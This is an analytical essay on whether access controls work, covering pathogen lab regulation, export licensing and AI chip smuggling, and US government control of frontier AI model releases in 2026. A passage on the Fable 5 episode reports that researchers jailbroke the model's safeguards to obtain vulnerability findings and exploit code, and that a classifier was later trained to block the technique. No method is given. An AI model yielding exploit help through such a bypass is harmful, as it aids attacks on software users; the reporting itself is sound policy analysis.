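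The program's defenders wanted to keep it at the CDC because inspectors could consult the agency's scientists about unfamiliar equipment and the CDC could respond quickly in an emergency. In 2015, for example, the program had to respond to the discovery that a Defense Department laboratory had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories. In Britain, a separate health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens. An American equivalent would be more independent, but it would have to hire or borrow much of the expertise the CDC already has.

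The agencies responded more fully to GAO than BIS did after GAO's audit of export licensing. In September 2017 they adopted written criteria that group violations by risk and list the possible penalties. That December they adopted a procedure under which each agency leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and both directors check who is in charge before an inspection starts. An outside review in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence, and the program had acted on several by September 2020. GAO now lists all 11 of its 2017 recommendations as implemented and has also closed those from 2016.

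But the new inspection procedure is narrower than the 2015 agreement. The CDC leads inspections of laboratories run by the Agriculture Department's inspection service, but not necessarily those run by the department's other agencies. So at least one of the three inspections that GAO criticized, at an Agricultural Research Service laboratory, would be acceptable under the new procedure. The CDC can also inspect other laboratories in its own parent department, which CDC officials don't consider a conflict of interest.

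The written criteria should make favoritism easier to detect. An outside reviewer could compare how often the program referred federal and private laboratories for investigation over violations in the same risk category. The program referred only one laboratory in 2024, so a single year may have too few cases for a useful comparison, but a decade of records might be enough.

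## Whether the controls reduce misuse

The delays and the risk of favoritism would be easier to accept if the controls kept dangerous technology away from people who would misuse it. The argument that they do depends on four premises:

- People who would misuse a technology apply for permission to use it.
- Officials can tell those people apart from the other applicants.
- Once officials grant access, it stays with the approved user and the approved use.
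- People whom officials refuse can't easily get the same thing, or something nearly as good, elsewhere.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a technology. Half of them apply, and officials refuse 40 of those 50. If half of the 40 then find a substitute, the screening has stopped only 20 of the 100, even though officials refused 80 percent of the dangerous applications. Leaks from approved users would reduce the benefit further.

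### Do would-be misusers apply?

Some controls do reduce misuse. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a Maryland supplier on the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up, and the supplier sent them. Owning the bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. His case helped persuade Congress to order controls on transfers the following year. Today a supplier may ship plague bacteria only to a registered laboratory, so a false letterhead would no longer be enough.

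Some people who misuse restricted materials never ask for permission. In 2013 a Mississippi man and a Texas woman, in unrelated cases, mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama. Ricin is a select agent, but it comes from castor beans, which anyone can buy, so neither of them needed access to a registered laboratory.

Most exports never reach a licensing officer either. Companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023, or 0.4 percent of all US exports, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. They exported another $18.2 billion under exceptions that let them ship controlled goods without applying for a license. A small part of the remaining trade is harmful. Iranian drones that came down in Ukraine contained American-branded parts, including ordinary electronics that a manufacturer could sell to much of the world without a license.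 A middleman could then forward these to Iran.

In 2009 GAO investigators showed how a smuggler could avoid BIS altogether. They set up a fake company and bought night-vision scopes, gyroscope chips and other sensitive equipment from American sellers, who didn't need a license for a sale inside the country. They then mailed harmless replicas of some of the items to a country known as a transit point for smugglers, and nobody stopped the packages.

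The Commerce Department's inspector general later found that BIS had deliberately left a gap in its controls. Since October 2022, American companies haven't needed a license to release certain technology for advanced chips to Chinese nationals in the United States. BIS and the other agencies reasoned that a license requirement could slow American innovation, and that companies already had good reasons to protect their secrets. Their reasoning may be right, but BIS had no program for testing whether the companies' precautions worked.

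A license requirement can also deter people who never apply. An unlicensed sale is a crime, so a smuggler needs false papers, middlemen and a willingness to risk prison. Some people presumably give up, though nobody can count them. In fiscal 2023 BIS announced a record number of convictions, which could mean that investigators had improved, that smuggling had grown, or both.

### AI chips that reach China

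Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) estimates that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed those sales in December 2025. The figures cover different periods and chips, but they suggest that smugglers have delivered many times more chips than licensed exporters.

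Most of the smugglers had no reason to apply for a license. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could generally buy advanced chips without one, as long as its ultimate parent wasn't based in China or certain other restricted countries. A smuggler could therefore use a plausible front company there instead of seeking approval from BIS.

Trade statistics fit this account. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Customs services sometimes record the same shipment differently, especially if it passes through a third place such as Hong Kong, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies shipments through Southeast Asia as a likely route,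 using Chinese government records and company data as well as trade figures. Chinese universities also appear to have acquired restricted chips.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company in the case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. If the sale had required a license, a licensing officer might have noticed this and asked where the company planned to run the servers.

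The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, is less clear. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The initial shortfall may therefore have been due to poor records rather than a crime.

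Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips could be a small share of Nvidia's sales and still be a large share of China's computing power.

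However, remote use was generally legal, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. The chip stayed where the exporter had sent it, but the company got most of what the controls were supposed to deny it.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close both routes. Front companies in Malaysia and the four other countries it singles out now generally have to apply, because the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is also meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's press release (BIS, 2026). The bureau also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is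 unusual for a regulation that BIS issues and enforces.

The remote-access requirement applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese and certain other customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of computing speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished one.

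The new rule makes more of the likely misusers apply, or lie to avoid applying, but a smuggler can set up the next front company in a sixth country. The data center requirement applies only if the exporter knows or has strong reason to suspect how the customer will use the chips, so a customer who hides the arrangement well may escape it. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

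### Can officials pick out the dangerous applicants?

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a pathogen, and 10 of them are dangerous. Officials have a screen that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 2 percent of everyone else. If they refuse everyone the screen flags, they get these results:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 8 | 200 | 208 |
| Approved | 2 | 9,790 | 9,792 |
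| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

This impressive screen reduces the share of dangerous people among those with access from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,900. But officials also refuse about 200 innocent people, or 25 for every dangerous person they stop. Because so few applicants are dangerous, even a small error rate leads officials to refuse far more innocent people than dangerous ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm one dangerous person could do. It might well be for smallpox, but not for a mid-range computer chip. Stricter screening can also turn away many more harmless applicants. If officials could catch a ninth dangerous applicant only by flagging 10 percent of the harmless ones, they would refuse about 800 more harmless people to stop one more dangerous person.

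A flag usually works better as a reason to investigate. Officials would then look closely at 208 files instead of 10,000. If this review cleared nine out of ten innocent people and none of the dangerous ones, officials would refuse only about 20 innocent applicants and still stop all 8 dangerous ones.

Officials rarely find out whom they wrongly approved, so they may believe that they catch 8 in 10 dangerous applicants when they catch only 1 in 10. A high approval rate doesn't show that they are missing people, because if 1 in 1,000 applicants is dangerous, even a perfect screen would approve 99.9 percent of applicants.

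Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee have nevertheless argued for years that BIS approves too much. In 2021 they released records showing that BIS had approved licenses worth more than $100 billion for suppliers of Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in a little over five months. In a December 2023 report they called for a much stricter policy toward China.

These critics mainly argue that the Chinese government can make any Chinese company share technology with the military, so nearly every advanced sale is dangerous. If they are right, BIS should start from a presumption of denial instead of asking whether a particular Chinese buyer is trustworthy, but that policy would block many harmless sales if they are wrong. Better screening can't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides would classify the same applicants differently.

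The Commerce Department's inspector general reached a more favorable conclusion after auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved from October 2017 through September 2022. They found that none of the 76 approvals violated the regulations. But if the auditors chose the files at random, the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 4 percent across all the approvals, or nearly 700 licenses. The audit also tested only whether officials had followed the rules. It did not examine what buyers later did with the goods, or whether the rules were too lax, as the House critics argued.

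Officials can't flag a dangerous applicant if the name isn't in their records. In June 2006, GAO examined the watchlist that BIS used to screen the parties to each application. The list had about 50,000 names, but auditors who checked it against public government documents found 147 missing:

| Missing from the watchlist | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Parties the State Department had barred from defense exports for export violations | 60 |
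| Others whom authorities had investigated or charged over export violations, most of them convicted | 52 |
| Organizations that had committed acts of terror | 28 |
| Export violators whom BIS itself had barred | 5 |
| Foreign companies that BIS couldn't confirm were genuine | 2 |

BIS had left at least two parties off the list because each employee involved thought somebody else had added them. The bureau had no written definition of who belonged on the list and didn't regularly check it for gaps.

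The computer system also didn't check every party to an application. It compared the watchlist with names in only five boxes on the form, but BIS told applicants to list additional parties in a sixth. GAO found at least 1,187 applications over eight years with parties whom the system wouldn't have screened. BIS officials could check those names by hand, but they had no systematic way to find the applications. They thought that review by other departments reduced the risk, but officials at Defense and State told GAO that they expected BIS to have done the screening already.

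GAO didn't show that a terrorist had obtained a license through these gaps, and 147 names are a small addition to 50,000. But they are the easiest names to screen for, because the government had already publicly identified these people. A screen that misses them is unlikely to catch a front company with no history.

That audit is 20 years old, and BIS was already planning a new screening system then. The bureau's more recent problem is that it can investigate few applicants in depth. In fiscal 2023 the unit that assembles intelligence on foreign buyers provided information on 629 applications, about one in 60. If officials chose those 629 well, this may be a sensible use of a small staff, much like looking closely at the 208 flagged files.

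### Does approved access stay where officials granted it?

BIS sends officers to visit foreign buyers before or after shipment. It completed more than 1,500 of these end-use checks in fiscal 2023, which was a record at the time. That was about one check for every 25 applications it processed that year.

Even that ratio overstates how often BIS visits an ordinary licensed buyer. According to Senate testimony by Kurland (2024), a senior enforcement official at BIS, the overwhelming majority of the checks in 2023 targeted companies in third countries that might be supplying Russia or Iran. BIS had good reasons to concentrate on these companies during the war in Ukraine, but many of them may have received goods that didn't need a license.

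Shepardson reported that in an earlier count, about 75 percent of 1,151 checks had favorable results. BIS picks many of the companies it visits because something looks wrong, so the results don't show what share of all buyers are suspect. To estimate how often licensed goods are diverted, BIS would have to visit some buyers at random. Even 200 random visits a year would give a useful answer.

BIS also needs the foreign government's cooperation to check buyers. Axelrod (2023), then the head of export enforcement, told Congress that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before BIS changed its policy in October 2022. Judging by the inspector general's total, BIS was approving about 3,600 exports to China a year in that period, or roughly 7,000 exports while its officers couldn't visit the buyers.

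The new policy gave a foreign government 60 days to allow a check that BIS had requested. If the check had not taken place by then, BIS could put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade harder. After another 60 days, it could move the buyer to the stricter Entity List. China soon began to cooperate, and BIS completed more than 130 checks there in about a year. This is good evidence that officials can get access when a refusal has consequences. However, a check shows only where an item was on the day of the visit, and the buyer could resell it the following week.

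With pathogens, the main worry is misuse by someone approved to handle them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland who worked on anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from.

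If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attack, the case is strong evidence against relying on a records check. Ivins had legitimate access before the attack and kept it for years after Congress introduced the new screening. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it. To learn of it, officials would have needed to examine his medical records or listen to people who knew him, because the list of restricted persons covers mental illness only when there has been a formal commitment or legal ruling. The suitability reviews that employers now carry out for the most dangerous agents are partly a response to his case.

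An approved laboratory can also lose control of a pathogen by accident. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax spores in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead ones. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that treated anthrax spores with radiation and shipped them to laboratories developing detection equipment. The radiation hadn't always killed every spore, and Dugway's tests had missed the live ones. The Army had been sending out such samples for more than a decade. Some people took antibiotics as a precaution, but nobody became ill.

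Better vetting of Dugway's staff wouldn't have helped, because nobody was trying to do harm. Many of the recipients weren't registered to hold anthrax, since dead spores don't require registration. The screening had given them no reason to take precautions against live spores.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses of select agents in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems, such as a scientist using up a vial without updating the inventory. These reports are reassuring about accidental loss but less so about theft, because a dishonest scientist could take a tiny amount of bacteria, grow more elsewhere and leave every vial in place.

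There is little evidence on misuse in Schedule I research. The DEA requires researchers to report thefts and significant losses, but it doesn't appear to publish a figure for Schedule I researchers. They may divert drugs very rarely, or the DEA may not have counted the cases. The potential scale of diversion is small in any case. A trial that gives 40 patients one 25-milligram dose of psilocybin each, a common dose in depression studies, needs one gram in total. A researcher with a kilogram of a fentanyl-related substance would be a much more serious concern, so the DEA has little reason to impose the same precautions on both.

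### Can people get the same thing elsewhere?

Strict controls on the one gram of psilocybin in the trial do almost nothing to reduce illegal use, because recreational users have a substitute. They can grow the mushrooms at home, which is much easier than stealing the drug from a hospital safe. The controls may still keep a dishonest researcher from selling a very pure product.

The value of controlling a pathogen depends partly on whether it occurs in nature. Many select agents do, and laboratories reported finding them in 1,484 cases in 2024, mostly in samples from sick people and animals. The 214 cases reported to the CDC for *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia, included 145 human samples. A person who wanted to cause harm would still need a dangerous strain and considerable skill, so controlling well-studied laboratory strains has some value. Controls are far more valuable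 for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature and has only two official stocks, one in the United States and one in Russia.

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's best chips can buy Chinese chips, import less powerful American ones under license, rent the best ones abroad or buy from smugglers. None of these options is as good as buying the best chips freely. Chinese AI models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed attributes this partly to export controls and partly to the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

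### What two quiet decades can show

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that handle select agents such as Ebola virus and plague bacteria. Since the program began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died because of work with these agents in a regulated laboratory, and no member of the public is known to have become ill because of it. The program also reports no outbreaks among animals or plants from such work.

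The claim doesn't rule out illnesses among workers who recovered, and it excludes strains that the program has exempted from the select agent rules. In 2009, for example, a University of Chicago scientist died after catching plague from a weakened strain that he studied. The program doesn't count his death because that strain was exempt.

It is also hard to know how many disasters there would have been without the program. The 2001 letters are the only well-documented attack in which someone used a laboratory pathogen to kill people in the United States. If there would be one such attack every 30 years on average without the controls, the chance of having none in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would be 48 percent. If the controls cut the risk in half, the chance would be 69 percent. A period without an attack is therefore somewhat more likely if the controls work, but it would not be surprising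 if they didn't.

If attacks would otherwise happen every five years on average and the controls did nothing, the chance of 22 years without one would be only about 1 percent. The absence of attacks therefore suggests that either the controls work or such attacks were never that likely.

Accidents are more common than misuse, so we can learn more from them. Laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents in 2024. A release is an incident, such as a spill or a needle injury, in which someone may have been exposed or an agent escaped its primary containment. None of the releases made anyone ill. Only 83 of the reports came from registered laboratories, and the other 190 came from unregistered places such as hospital laboratories.

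After these releases, 69 people from registered laboratories and 876 from unregistered ones received medical care or monitoring. This difference could arise even if registration did not make laboratories safer. Staff at a registered laboratory know what they are working with, but an unregistered laboratory typically doesn't know that a patient's sample contains a select agent until it has tested it, and by then its staff may have handled the sample on an open bench. A fairer comparison would be between the same laboratories before and after they registered, or with similar work on pathogens just outside the list.

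BIS hasn't had good comparisons either. GAO found in 2006 that the bureau had never systematically evaluated whether its licensing protected national security. It hadn't even determined how many approved licenses led to exports. A senior official told the auditors that "it stands to reason" that the controls had limited some parties' access to American technology. Commerce disputed GAO's findings. The bureau's 2023 report still consisted mostly of measures of activity, such as applications processed, convictions and names added to lists, all of which can rise while misuse stays the same.

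### Why leaky controls may still be worth having

Defenders can reply that the controls can be useful without being perfect. A smuggler who has to set up a front company, bribe a warehouse manager and pay a premium will deliver fewer chips than one who can order from a catalog. If half of China's AI computing power comes from smuggling and remote access, Chinese companies want far more American chips than they can buy openly. BIS also reported that China's main chipmakers scaled back their plans after the October 2022 restrictions.

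Supporters of the controls can also object that it is unreasonable to demand statistical proof about rare catastrophes, because getting it would mean waiting for a disaster. If the controls cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they would save five lives a year on average, but several decades without an attack would provide almost no evidence of this.

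This is a good reply to the claim that the controls are useless, but a weaker defense of judging each application separately, because much of the evidence concerns restrictions in general. Chinese companies might be just as far behind under a fixed limit on chip performance with no licenses. A laboratory's locks and inventory rules could prevent many thefts even if officials had no discretion over who could register. To show that case-by-case decisions add something, defenders need evidence that officials spot dangerous applicants a simple rule would have let through, or safely approve people it would have stopped.

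Officials could collect that evidence without waiting for a disaster, by submitting fictitious applications with realistic warning signs. GAO has tried this with licenses for radioactive material. In 2016 it reported that its investigators had applied on behalf of three invented companies. Regulators refused two and approved the third, and the investigators used that license to arrange purchases from two sellers. Three applications are too few to estimate how many dangerous buyers get through. But if GAO mixed 50 fictitious chip buyers into the tens of thousands of applications BIS handles each year, it could learn whether licensing officers stop most of them or hardly any.

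## Government control of access to frontier AI models in 2026

In early 2026, American AI companies still decided who could use their newest models, and no law required them to get a license. By July, U.S. officials had forced one company to withdraw two models, listed the organizations that could regain access to one of them, and asked another company to delay a public launch.

All of this concerned frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level at the time. Officials worried mainly about hacking, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or attack it.

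### Project Glasswing

On April 7, the San Francisco company Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could use it to fix their own software. It named 11, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and left more than 40 others unnamed. Organizations given access to a frontier model before or instead of the public became known as trusted partners.

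On June 2 Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organizations could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

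A company that wanted to join could at least see what Anthropic was looking for. But Anthropic had as much discretion as any licensing officer, and a hospital software firm that it left out could not appeal. It also had a conflict of interest, since Amazon, one of the launch partners, is a major investor in Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran a similar program called Daybreak.

### A voluntary review

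On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
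- The developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government would "collaborate" to select the partners.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, not before its public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a company could follow every step and still not know when it could sell its product. The order also states a broad purpose for early access but no detailed criteria for choosing partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order also left "covered frontier model" undefined, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

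The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This prevents officials from citing that section as their authority to require a license, but another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. The statement is therefore legally narrower than the promise of no licensing that many people took it to be.

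### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter, according to Fortune (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

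At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

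The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. An administration official replied that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An ordinary export license would have settled much of this argument by putting the approval and its conditions in writing.

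The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, so it applied only to Anthropic. The letter described a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

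### Why Americans lost access too

Under the letter, American citizens and permanent residents could have kept using both models. Anthropic shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The requirement was also hard to meet inside a business. An American bank with a Canadian engineer on a work visa would have had to keep that engineer away from the model, and Anthropic had to do the same with its own foreign staff. A company that shares chip designs with a few dozen engineers can check their papers, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. A complete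 shutdown put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible on its own.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop an attacker from getting this particular help.

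Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

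Officials could reasonably have worried that if one trick got past Fable 5's safeguards, a better one might unlock everything the safeguards blocked, which would be more serious than the flaws in the report. They couldn't rule that out on a Friday afternoon. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

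That is a sensible reason for a short pause, but a weaker one for keeping the model from the public for 19 days, which gave Anthropic and the government time to test what the jailbreak could do. Anthropic says it found no access through the jailbreak to the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published an assessment that would let outsiders check either claim.

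### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent to Canada. The Commerce Department could block this only by treating it as an export.

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

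Neither provision fits well. The second concerns a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national, including those from Canada and Britain. On the first, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked who would decide when to restore access and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

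The meaning of "release" is a harder problem, because a deemed export occurs only if a company releases technology or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software isn't an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. Fable 5's users never see its source code or its weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine what a model can do.

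Commerce could argue that a user can extract the technology indirectly, through distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models by training their own on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can sometimes work backward from an ordinary finished program to its source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export.

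I find this reply persuasive as it applies to customers. Commerce has a much better case on Anthropic's own foreign engineers, since some of them work directly with the weights, which are the technology itself. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But that would justify restricting certain answers, and the letter restricted the whole model.

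Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority under the statute, which is one of the few arguments against an export control that a court can still hear. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may let it avoid a ruling. Until a court or Congress settles whether the statute allows such a directive, Commerce can use the same legal theory against another company, which would have only hours to decide whether to obey or risk prosecution.

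### A list of names

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 only for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Everyone else still needed a license, and nobody could use Fable 5.

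The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Programmers paid for this with more interruptions, because the classifier also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
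- staff and computing power for the government's tests
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks
- its reports on threats before it published them.

These promises resemble license conditions, although Anthropic presented them as voluntary and partly as a continuation of earlier work. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" as a reason for easing the controls. Outsiders can't tell which promises, if any, Anthropic had to make to get its models back.

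The government kept some say in which partners got Mythos 5 after it lifted the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give the model to more Glasswing partners, at home or abroad, but it wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government to do so.

### OpenAI gets a request

OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it first released the model only to what it called a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." The company described the limit as short-term, and Axios reported that OpenAI had said such government reviews were not sustainable.

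Reports differ on how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* both report that the government had approved them. The difference matters because a company that only shares a list can in principle ignore an objection, though doing so would have been risky for OpenAI two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

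On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public had waited 12 days for the model. As far as is known, OpenAI received no order, and it had no denial to appeal. Neither the company nor the government published the standard that the model had met.

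### The White House takes over the choice

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun dictating which organizations could use the latest models. Its story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. One said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. A person familiar with the matter said the White House would decide through "Gold Eagle," a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week.

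The executive order gave the clearinghouse the job of coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order covers the choice of partners separately, under the voluntary framework, and gives the clearinghouse no part in it. The two jobs overlap, because officials who know which power companies have unrepaired flaws also know which ones could use the help. But if CNBC's source is right, an office set up to share information had gained control over access without any public decision to give it that power.

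A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases. The official said that any testing or meetings are voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies."

Lutnick had described it differently two weeks earlier. He wrote in a post about the end of the controls that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The two statements are consistent if the official meant the voluntary program and Lutnick meant the export controls. A company planning its next launch would still have to consider both the program and the controls.

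### The framework nobody outside can read

The executive order's deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1. A few days earlier, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would truly be voluntary. The White House met with leading technology companies on August 4 and finished the framework that month but didn't publish it.

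The White House's framework for vetting AI models would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. There is a practical case for the exemption, because a list of trusted partners would be pointless once such a model was public. But it would also mean that officials review models they could withdraw later and exempt some that nobody could withdraw.

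The NSA took a key role in the testing. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, late August 2026).

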